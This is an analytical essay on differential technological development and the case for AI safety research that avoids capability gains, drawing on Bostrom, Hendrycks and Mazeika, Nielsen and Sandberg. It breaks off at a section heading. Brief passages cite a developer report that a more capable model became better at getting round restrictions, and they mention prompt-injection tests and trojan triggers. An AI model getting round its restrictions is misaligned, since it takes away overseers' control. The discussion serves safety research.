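# Differential technological development and the case for avoiding capability gains in machine learning safety research

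## Safety research, general capabilities and the side effect at issue

AI safety research tries to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do, but it often makes those systems more capable too. Suppose a new training method makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon, more reliably. The method also makes the chatbot better at following every other instruction, from repairing a computer program to planning an experiment. It isn't obvious whether this makes the world safer overall. Fewer people will get dangerous help simply by asking. But anyone who finds a way round the refusals now has a more competent assistant, other developers can copy the method and leave the refusals out, and the field has moved a little closer to systems that may be much harder to control.

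Safety research sometimes also advances AI capabilities, which raises the question of when a researcher should decline such work. The question goes back to a principle the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applied this principle to the choice of research projects and advised safety researchers to avoid improving the general capabilities of AI systems. Whether this is good advice depends on factual questions that informed people disagree about, including how soon very capable AI will arrive and how much one researcher's work affects a large field.

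### How machine learning research proceeds

Nearly all current AI comes from machine learning, in which programmers write a procedure for learning from examples instead of writing the rules a system should follow. The procedure produces a model. In the systems that matter here, the model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its performance. No programmer chooses the final weights, and it is very hard to tell from them what the model will do.

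The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a leading model. They first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months of computing power ("compute") from tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then refines for use. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

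Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a post-training technique that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. People compare or rate samples of the model's output. In the usual version, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Developers use RLHF both to make models refuse dangerous requests and to make them write better summaries and code.

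Researchers test whether a new method works by running the model on a benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a metric that reduces the results to a single score, often with a public leaderboard to encourage competition. Scores can overstate a model's ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train a model for the test. Still, most methods get attention through a higher score on a respected benchmark, and other groups then build on them.

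Methods spread quickly once they are public. Researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for neural networks, in 2017, and most of the leading general-purpose models now use it. Abilities can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to refine smaller models, in one case at a reported cost of about $10,000, excluding pre-training.

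Ideas as big as the transformer come along only once every several years. According to *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, a safety method that makes a model slightly better at everything is the same kind of contribution as those that push the field forward, though it may be a very small one.

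### What safety research covers

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, define machine learning safety research as research aimed at making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe ones. They divide it into four areas:

- Robustness: making models that withstand attackers and unusual situations.
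- Monitoring: detecting malicious use and discovering unexpected or hidden functions in a model.
- Alignment: building models that represent human values, including those that are hard to specify, and act on them safely.
- Systemic safety: reducing wider risks in how people and institutions handle AI, for instance by using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

Hendrycks and Mazeika connect these areas to a formula from general risk analysis, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact, and the formula is not meant for numerical calculation. In their example, the owners of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building the plant far from any town, and vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. In AI, alignment makes the model itself less hazardous, monitoring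 reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety works on all three factors. More reliable refusals lower the risk from the chatbot, but greater competence makes it a larger hazard if someone gets past them, so the overall risk could rise or fall.

A safer model is not the same as a more capable one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is far more capable than GPT-2 but may rate worse on a safety benchmark because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

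### General capabilities

General capabilities are abilities that help an AI system with most tasks. Safety researchers who use the term include prediction, classification, reasoning, planning, optimisation, making long sequences of decisions, generating and compressing data, doing research, and self-improvement. They also include efficiency and scalability, although these belong more to the method than to the model, presumably because cheaper training yields a more capable model for the same money. Helpfulness and following clear instructions count too, so the chatbot's improvement at following instructions is by definition a gain in general capabilities.

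General capabilities contrast with narrow applications, such as a better climate model, which helps climatologists but does almost nothing for an AI system's ability to write software or plan. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that "general" refers to typical tasks and environments, since no system can be good at every task that a mathematician could define. The boundary between general and narrow is blurry. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. Someone worried about machines that plan and reason would more naturally group it with narrow applications like the climate model.

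### Capability externalities

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who had no say in it. A factory that pollutes a river keeps its profits while the towns downstream bear the damage, so its owners pollute more than they would if they had to pay for it. By analogy, a capability externality is an increase in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of research meant to improve safety.

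Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with three imaginary models. A researcher wants to improve model A's score on some measure of safety. Model B has a higher score but is otherwise no more capable than A. Model C also has the higher score, but it is more capable in general, and this extra capability is the externality. B is more clearly an improvement in safety than C. Because a more intelligent model may avoid more accidents but may also do more damage if someone misuses it or nobody can control it, Hendrycks and Mazeika do not say that C is worse or that capabilities are bad in themselves. They recommend measuring the effects on both safety and general capabilities and improving the balance between them, which they loosely call a safety-capabilities ratio.

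Unlike a factory owner, who has no use for dirty water, a company that employs safety researchers can profit from a more capable model, while any added risk falls mostly on other people. Commercial incentives will therefore tend to favour safety work with large capability externalities over safety work with none, which makes the problem harder than pollution.

It can also be hard to tell which part of a result improves safety and which part is a side effect. RLHF is the usual example. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard training on user preferences over a broad range of tasks as a predictable source of capability gains, because people who rate summaries, answers and code prefer the work of smarter models. Someone whose main fear is that AI systems will disregard what people want would see the same training as clearly alignment work. Truthfulness, another common safety goal, is easier to divide.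 Hendrycks and Mazeika split it into accuracy (being right), calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, so they suggest that researchers who want to help safety work on the other two.

Advances in general capabilities can also improve safety metrics. Pre-training, for example, makes models more accurate and has also improved several measures of robustness and monitoring. When safety scores rise with capabilities in this way, a higher score may show only that the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) found it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks avoid this problem.

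### Existential risk, timelines and counterfactual impact

Most people who object to more capable software are worried about existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted in 2022 that people often thought such a catastrophe from AI unlikely, with some estimating a single-digit percentage chance over the next century.

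Hendrycks and Mazeika also gave a reason to care about small changes in a small probability. Engineers sometimes express reliability in "nines". If p is the probability of avoiding failure, the number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Most products eventually become reliable enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that this does not apply to existential catastrophe, which can happen only once. If we assume for simplicity that the danger is constant over time, each further nine makes the catastrophe ten times less likely in any given period and humanity's average remaining lifetime ten times longer. For example, raising safety per century from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the average wait from 100 centuries to 1,000. Even a slight push to capabilities from a single paper can therefore seem worth worrying about, provided it affects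 the risk at all.

How capability gains might affect the risk depends partly on timelines, which are estimates of when AI systems will reach some specified high level of capability. These estimates depend greatly on the level specified. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and by that definition it is nearly here.

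In November 2026 Mollick judged Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, to be "almost" there, often at the level of an expert but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models the research group Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard it sets for employees. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's code and runs well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people, while people still choose most of the problems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cites an outside estimate that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Because doing research is a general capability, gains in capabilities can now help produce further gains.

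The counterfactual impact of an action is the difference between what happens if someone does it and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose another laboratory would have found the chatbot training method six months later. A researcher who publishes it now brings forward both the better refusals and the better instruction-following by six months, which is a much smaller effect than if nobody else would have found the method. But perhaps the other laboratory would have found only a way to improve instruction-following, since customers pay for that. Publishing would then still bring the capability gain forward by only six months, but it might bring the refusals forward by years, which makes the case for publishing much better. Both dates are guesses, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the researcher had worked on something else, and it is tempting for researchers to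 guess in favour of the project they already want to do.

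## Differential technological development as a principle

Bostrom introduced differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks, as a way to deal with dangerous technologies that nobody can reliably ban. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes the short passage almost in full. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, someone will probably develop it. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so a ban will leak, at least if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories.
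2. A leaky ban is good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. For others, such as tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal.
3. People can still affect how fast technologies develop, and potentially the order in which they arrive.
4. Once many parties have a technology, it is extremely hard to stop it spreading further, so defences should be in place before then.
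5. We should therefore slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

Bostrom qualified the third step by adding that our power depends on how we define "we". A government that funds most of a field's research can greatly change how fast the field advances, but a single scientist usually can't.

His main example was nanotechnology, by which he meant the still hypothetical ability to build objects atom by atom. He worried about self-replicating devices that could destroy the biosphere, and wanted defences deployed before many independent powers could build such devices. In biotechnology he favoured vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and wanted to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

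Some developments help attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom called these neutral from a security perspective, though they might still be useful against natural hazards. He made an exception for countries "we identify as responsible", whose neutral developments he counted as advantageous because they widen the lead over potential enemies. Whether an invention is neutral or desirable therefore depends on which country develops it and on who decides whether that country is responsible.

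### Superintelligence as a protective technology

In the same passage, Bostrom recommended building superintelligence early. A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom listed it among the technologies most worth promoting because it could reduce many other risks. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he thought superintelligence should come first. He acknowledged its dangers, but said we would have to face them eventually anyway.

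Nielsen doubts the step about nanotechnology. If superintelligence helps the designers of weapons more than the designers of defences, it makes the situation worse. He also suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an example of the principle, and wonders whether this has more to do with what people happen to be worried about. Around 2002 there was a lot of public worry about nanotechnology and less about AI, and now it is the other way round. (Nielsen himself finds it at least plausible that superintelligence will turn out to be essential for protective work.)

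Bostrom's own assessment had changed by 2014, when he published the book *Superintelligence*. The book distinguishes state risks, such as an asteroid impact, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in some condition, from step risks, which come with a particular transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable largely because he judged the state risks of waiting to be low relative to the step risk from AI.

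The disagreement between the two positions is largely about whether preparation helps. If the step risk from AI is the same whenever the step happens, waiting only adds state risk, and earlier is better. If safety research lowers the step risk, waiting can be worth it, up to a point. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes where that point lies. Write r(t) for the probability that superintelligence arriving in year t causes an existential catastrophe, and s for the existential risk per year from everything else. As long as both are small, another year of delay lowers total risk if

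−r′(t) > s,

that is, if a year of safety research removes more risk than a year of waiting adds. To take made-up numbers, a year that cuts AI risk by 0.5 percentage points is worth waiting for if other dangers add 0.1. Safety research probably has diminishing returns, so eventually the yearly gain falls below 0.1 and further delay does harm. The paper concludes that an extra year might well help but that delaying for hundreds or thousands of years probably wouldn't be wise.

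The principle alone does not determine r or s. Bostrom held the same principle in 2002 and 2014 but gave very different advice about how fast to move towards AI. Someone has to judge which technologies are dangerous, and how dangerous they are, before anyone can draw advice from the principle.

### How the idea changed

*Superintelligence* also answers the objection that slowing research is futile because somebody will eventually develop any feasible technology. Bostrom largely accepts this premise. His technological completion conjecture holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. But it can still matter a great deal when a technology is developed, by whom and in what context, and funding decisions affect all three. *Differential technological development*, a collection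 of extracts on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes his remark that researchers almost never raise the futility objection when a government proposes to *increase* their funding, although it should apply equally well.

The reply is to influence the relative speed at which technologies develop. In a passage quoted in the same collection, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that relative speed might matter more than progress in general. He reasons that material progress must eventually level off because resources are finite. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the 19th century much more pleasant, but afterwards the same things would have happened 100 years sooner. Changing the order of inventions, however, could determine whether there is a long-run future at all. Others think faster growth might itself reduce existential risk, which would make the contrast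 between relative speed and general progress less sharp.

Bostrom restated the principle in a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing harmful acts. He kept the wording of *Superintelligence*, which differs from the 2002 version by placing special emphasis on slowing technologies that raise existential risk and by including natural risks among those that protective technologies should reduce. He also extended the principle to technologies that could devastate civilisation without ending it.

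Bostrom's 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. He points out that differential technological development makes sense only if the balls have different textures that give some clue to their colour. He also imagines elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. John von Neumann thought technologies and the sciences behind them were too intertwined to control selectively. In a 1955 article quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he argued that any separation into useful and harmful subjects would probably "diffuse into nothing in a decade". A decade may still be useful if defences need only a few years. To locate dangerous technologies in advance, Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie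 effect* proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" of a strategy game. Such a map would be very valuable, but drawing it requires much of the foresight that is missing.

Other writers widened the principle beyond technology. Convergence Analysis, an existential risk research group, traces this to a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They argued that a good outcome from advanced AI also depends on solving problems in decision theory and value theory, which aren't technologies in the usual sense. They therefore proposed "differential intellectual progress", or prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this meant that safety work should outpace capability work, so that safe superhuman systems exist before arbitrary ones. The essayist Brian Tomasik went further and tentatively suggested advancing the social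 sciences and cosmopolitan attitudes relative to technology as a whole. He thinks technology increases risk on average, so he could not have put this suggestion in Bostrom's original terms.

Convergence Analysis adds that an action can reduce risk without doing good. For example, slowing a technology that is very slightly risky but hugely beneficial would satisfy the principle and could still be a mistake.

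The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), emphasizing acceleration. He wrote that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones may still reduce existential risk.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to turn the idea into something research funders and regulators could use. Their version is to exploit the ways in which some technologies reduce the risks of others, by changing their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three types of risk-reducing technology. The examples come from a related chapter by one of the co-authors, Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*:

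- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture on a fossil fuel power plant is one, and so are the code locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying the risky technology. Sandberg puts seat belts and airbags here, on the grounds that they leave the basic car unchanged.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

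The boundaries between the types are debatable (an airbag is arguably a modification of the car), but the types differ in how early they are needed. Sandberg notes that safety technologies often achieve little if engineers add them late. For example, the military resented the code locks on nuclear weapons, and the codes may have been deliberately set to a row of zeros. A substitute, such as solar power, can still be useful after the risky technology is widespread.

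Sandbrink and colleagues gradually made weaker claims for the idea. *Differential technology development* (2022) originally called it a "principle" of responsible innovation in its subtitle. A revision in December 2023 called it a "consideration" and described it as one lens for generating options, which people should then assess more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), also replaced the idea's name. In every version, the approach depends on being able to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible.

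### Whether bans deserve more credit

Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are well worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also questions whether commercial potential is a fixed property of a technology. Public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, without a legal ban. Technologies also don't always spread quickly. Nielsen's example is ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Since 2018, the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up.

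This objection seems right, and Bostrom's own argument supports it. Leaks show that a ban can't keep a lucrative, easily made technology out of the world forever, but a ban might still delay it, and delaying dangerous technologies is half of what he recommends.

Attempts to restrict technologies have a mixed record, and none of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. He counts the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons as a success, since states agreed to it before anyone had used such weapons in battle. The ban on chemical weapons has been fairly effective, though some states have broken it. Restrictions on human reproductive cloning appear to have worked too, but only because hardly anyone wants it. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code is easy to copy, and decades of drug prohibition have done more to suppress research on drugs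 than to stop people using them. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

Advanced AI is a mixed case by these criteria. Training a leading model requires huge data centres, but the incentives are enormous and several companies and countries are competing. Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, write that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one actor, or a handful of coordinating actors, leads progress on it.

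Sandberg therefore puts more weight on speeding up protective technologies. Solar power is his best peaceful example. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. People who supported solar power when it was uncompetitive helped make it cheap later. Protective technologies without a large market won't become cheaper through growing sales in the same way.

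Acceleration also needs less agreement than restraint. Suppose n groups could each start a harmful project, and each independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and 50 groups, that is 92%. Sandberg and others call this the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps when a project really is protective, because only one funder has to see its value. But it equally helps a dangerous project that one funder has misclassified as protective, so a lot depends on how reliably people can tell protective projects from dangerous ones.

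### Hard cases

For existing technologies it is often easy to tell. Nielsen regards flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear examples of risk reduction. He finds that well-informed people disagree much more about cases like these:

- *Second-strike forces.* A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can devastate its enemy, which sounds offensive. The purpose of the capability is to deter anyone from attacking in the first place, which sounds defensive. Which of these dominates may depend on the country's institutions, its military doctrine and how easily it could use the same forces to strike first.
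- *Missile shields.* Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" system was supposed to protect the United States from long-range missiles. Many analysts objected that a country less vulnerable to retaliation is more able, and more likely, to attack first, and that the Soviet Union might do something rash in response.
- *Vaccines.* A government could deny a vaccine to some group, or vaccinate its own people before releasing a pathogen. Nielsen still considers vaccines clearly protective overall, but can imagine exceptions, such as a vaccine developed as part of a biological weapons programme.
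- *Geoengineering.* Large-scale intervention in the climate might limit global warming. It might also disrupt the Indian monsoon, which would affect the food security of a considerable part of the world's population. In 2019 Bostrom advised against developing any form that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own.

In each of these cases, the danger depends on who has the technology, what else they have and how others respond. A missile shield shared by all nuclear powers would have very different effects from one that a single power owns. Bostrom partly recognised this when he made an exception for responsible countries and later remarked on who develops a technology and in what context. The danger also depends on the time horizon. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a study of how states adopted the atomic bomb and became locked into it,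 describes long-run reliance on nuclear weapons as a recipe for catastrophe. If so, a second-strike force could make war less likely for decades and still belong on the list of dangerous technologies.

Experts can misjudge a technology even when they have strong incentives to get it right. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation to help design the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with research that deliberately makes pathogens more transmissible, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to see its effects. Prediction is especially hard for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are numerous,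 indirect and both good and bad. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the principle to AI research, as Hendrycks and Mazeika did with individual papers and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares did with whole lines of work.

Nielsen isn't sure that the category is well enough defined to be useful, and is looking for alternatives. In the meantime he recommends regularly re-evaluating whether a line of work reduces risk, using independent assessments from diverse sources. He also suggests prediction markets and more historical research on which technologies had surprising consequences. This seems like good advice, and it applies to funders, since labelling a ten-year programme protective may be right at the start but wrong by the end.

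Another response is to build technologies that are harder to misuse. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether technologies could be made to work only when they are actually being used for defence. Their design would then settle whether they count as defensive, though it's hard to see how this could work for something as abstract as a research result.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a reason for slowing down that doesn't depend on classifying technologies. In its economic model, society doesn't know at first whether a technology is harmful but learns over time. Moving slowly is valuable because the evidence can arrive before the technology is in use everywhere. In an extension of the model, a harmful technology can also become safe, and wider use makes this happen more slowly or, at best, no faster. Delay then allows time for protective work as well as learning. This helps with Nielsen's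 problem because ignorance about a technology becomes a reason for caution instead of an obstacle to applying the principle. But caution also delays the benefits of technologies that turn out to be harmless, so the argument needs some estimate of how bad the harm could be.

Slowing down is also not quite the same as keeping safeguards ahead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between consequential AI advances reaching deployment, τ_AI, with the time needed to assess each one and respond adequately, τ_response. If advances arrive every three months and a response takes six, then τ_AI < τ_response, which looks alarming. It doesn't follow that the world is becoming less safe. Each advance may be small, existing restrictions may already cover it, or the developer may hold it back until new controls are ready. What does imply a widening gap is

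dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt,

where C_AI stands for the capability of AI systems and C_control for the ability to control them. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so in practice this is a way of thinking about the problem and not something anyone can calculate. Still, it is a better guide than speed alone to research that improves both at once, because such research can narrow the gap or widen it depending on which of the two it improves more.

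## From sequencing technologies to choosing research directions

Bostrom wrote for societies that have to decide which technologies to fund, delay or ban. Twenty years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave similar advice to individual scientists deciding what to work on next. The explicit link between the two texts is small. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that safety researchers can "differentially" improve safety while others advance general capabilities, and at that word they cite Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which introduced differential technological development. They don't discuss how a principle about the order of inventions becomes a rule about which papers to write, or Bostrom's advice in the same passage to get superintelligence early.

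In the same year, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made the rule of minimizing capability externalities one of three pillars of Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of forum posts proposing a style of safety research. The other two pillars are to work the way the machine learning field already works, with measurable progress on small, concrete problems, and to consider the whole system around a model, including company incentives and safety culture. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted many more people to do safety research, and they thought it unsafe for a large community to advance capabilities in the name of safety. A field of thousands probably needs a simpler rule than judging each case on its merits, though a few careful people might be able to work that way.

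The argument for the rule goes roughly like this:

1. Making models more capable in general can help or harm safety.
2. A model can score higher on a safety metric merely because it has become more capable.
3. Many people already work on capabilities, while safety research is neglected.
4. There are enough safety problems on which researchers can make progress with hardly any effect on general capabilities.
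5. So safety researchers should choose those problems.

Premise 2 is the easiest to support. Hendrycks and Mazeika found in 2019 that pre-training raises some safety scores along with accuracy, and so does self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. By their 2022 standard, neither result would clearly count as a contribution to safety in particular, because people would have adopted both methods for accuracy anyway.

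The four premises do not quite establish the conclusion. A project that raised safety a lot and capabilities a little might still be the best one available, so the rule also requires a reason to prefer a clear benefit to a larger but less certain one.

### Whether capability helps or harms safety

Hendrycks and Mazeika support premise 1 with examples of abilities that can make a system both safer and more dangerous. An agent that understands the world better is less likely to cause damage it didn't foresee, but better at causing damage on purpose. A system that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible mistakes, but it can also achieve more difficult goals, including bad ones. They compare this to the difference between intellectual and moral virtues in people, since someone who is knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous isn't necessarily honest or kind.

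A leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, now provides some evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described it as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rated the overall risk from misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was much better at software engineering and cybersecurity, which also made it better at getting round restrictions, and people were letting it work with less supervision. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that Anthropic compared the situation to mountaineering, in which climbers hire experienced guides precisely so that they can go to dangerous places.

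Newer models aren't reliably better behaved. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour. But Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

These are a developer's judgements of its own products, and the models differ in many ways besides capability, so the judgements can't show how much of the added risk came from capability alone. But they are enough to support premise 1, which is a modest claim.

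The guide comparison also raises a problem for the rule. If people give more dangerous work to a model because it behaves well, a safety improvement with no capability externality could still raise risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a related worry, that safety work would create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them, and that the field should watch for the problem later. The time to watch for it has probably come for companies that now rely on their safety work when deciding how much freedom to give a model.

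### Crowded and neglected research

Hendrycks and Mazeika call it obvious that capability research isn't neglected, and give no figures. They explain that a problem may be neglected because it doesn't fit companies' short-term incentives, requires skills few researchers have, concerns rare or distant events, or lacks respectability. Work that makes models more useful to paying customers has none of these disadvantages, so this half of premise 3 seems safe to accept.

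In 2022, safety research was neglected in some areas and fairly busy in others. Hendrycks and Mazeika rated 12 safety problems for neglectedness on a rough three-point scale. They gave the highest rating to seven, including honesty, cooperation between AI systems, and power aversion (making models avoid gaining more power than they need). They gave the lowest to adversarial robustness, transparency and interpretable uncertainty. Hendrycks wrote that only a handful of people worked on power aversion and nobody worked on building AI systems that do moral philosophy. Transparency research, which tries to explain how models work internally, had a large community and several tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

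The ratings are now out of date. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that Google Brain, then one of the largest AI laboratories, had no safety research team. In 2026 Anthropic published a long report on the alignment risks of a single model, describing how the company monitors training, tests for hidden abilities and restricts what the model can do. Even so, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low. This suggests that safety research has grown a lot but may still be growing too slowly, as premise 3 requires.

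The crowding of capabilities research is a better reason for safety researchers not to work on capabilities than for them to avoid advancing capabilities by accident. If so many people work on capabilities that one more makes little difference, a small side effect of one safety researcher's work makes little difference too. Spending years on capabilities would still waste that researcher's time, because they could have done safety work instead. To show that the side effect itself does harm, defenders of the rule need a separate argument that some contributions are large enough to matter even in a crowded field.

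### Safety problems that barely touch capabilities

Hendrycks and Woodside give adversarial robustness and anomaly detection as examples for premise 4, and Hendrycks and Mazeika also use anomaly detection. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each image that causes the worst mistake, and the model then trains on the altered images. According to Hendrycks, nearly all robustness methods for vision models fail to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and adversarial training greatly reduces it. Automated attacks on text models don't improve general capabilities much either, but adversarial text written by people does seem to, presumably because hard questions from people are good practice for other questions.

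Anomaly detection means flagging inputs or events unlike those a model met in training, so that a person can review them or the system can fall back on a cautious policy. Most researchers in this area leave a trained model's weights unchanged and look for better ways to calculate how unusual an input is, so the model gets no better at anything else. More accurate models tend to be somewhat better at detecting anomalies, but Hendrycks estimates that even perfect accuracy would not come close to solving the problem.

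Hendrycks went through the other problems in the same way. Some of his judgements from 2022 were:

| Problem | Why progress need not raise general capabilities | How it still might |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Many methods adjust the confidence a finished model reports and leave its accuracy alone | Researchers may optimise the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy |
| Honesty | The aim is for models to output what they hold to be true, without learning more | Lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge and help people draw out more advanced abilities |
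| Trojans (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) | Attacks and defences are too specific to help with other tasks | Little risk expected |
| Power aversion | It restricts the model's options, which makes it less capable | Little risk expected, but companies and armies may not want it |
| Moral decision-making | Researchers can use the knowledge a model already has | Researchers may build better models of the world in order to predict the consequences of actions |
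| Cooperation | Researchers can give agents a disposition to help others | Training agents on cooperative games may make them better at games generally |
| Forecasting for political leaders | Much of the work is engineering on top of existing models | Prediction may be close to the essence of intelligence |

The right-hand column shows that choosing a topic isn't enough. Two people working on cooperation could affect capabilities very differently depending on how they go about it.

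Hendrycks included transparency on his list because he judged that it had no effect on capabilities, since its findings hadn't helped anyone improve a model. But they hadn't helped anyone fix a model's weaknesses either. This record is weak evidence about what would happen if the research succeeded, because developers could use explanations of how models work to make better ones.

*Safetywashing* partly tests premise 4 by comparing the scores of 26 chat models on safety benchmarks with an overall measure of their capabilities. Calibration and robustness against attacks that adapt to the model had little correlation with capabilities. Robustness on fixed sets of adversarial questions rose strongly with capabilities, so whether adversarial robustness is a separate problem from capabilities depends on the kind of attack. More capable models were more sycophantic (repeating the answer the user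 prefers) and had more knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

This is good evidence that greater capability won't solve every safety problem by itself, but much weaker evidence for premise 4, which requires that solving those problems would leave capabilities unchanged. Honesty research, for example, might uncover useful hidden knowledge even if capable models were no more honest than weak ones. Testing the premise requires applying a safety method and measuring what else the model gets better at.

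"Enough" is also ambiguous in premise 4. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a convincing case that safety researchers who avoid capability gains will have enough useful problems to work on, but they don't show that solving them would be enough to make very capable AI safe. Someone who thinks the central difficulty is getting a system to do what its operators intend could accept every entry in the table and still think it leaves out the main problem.

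*Safetywashing* makes this disagreement harder to see by defining AI safety as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general capabilities. Under that definition, if any safety work exists, some of it must barely affect capabilities. The important question is whether the separable problems include the most dangerous ones, which a definition can't settle.

### What changes between technologies and papers

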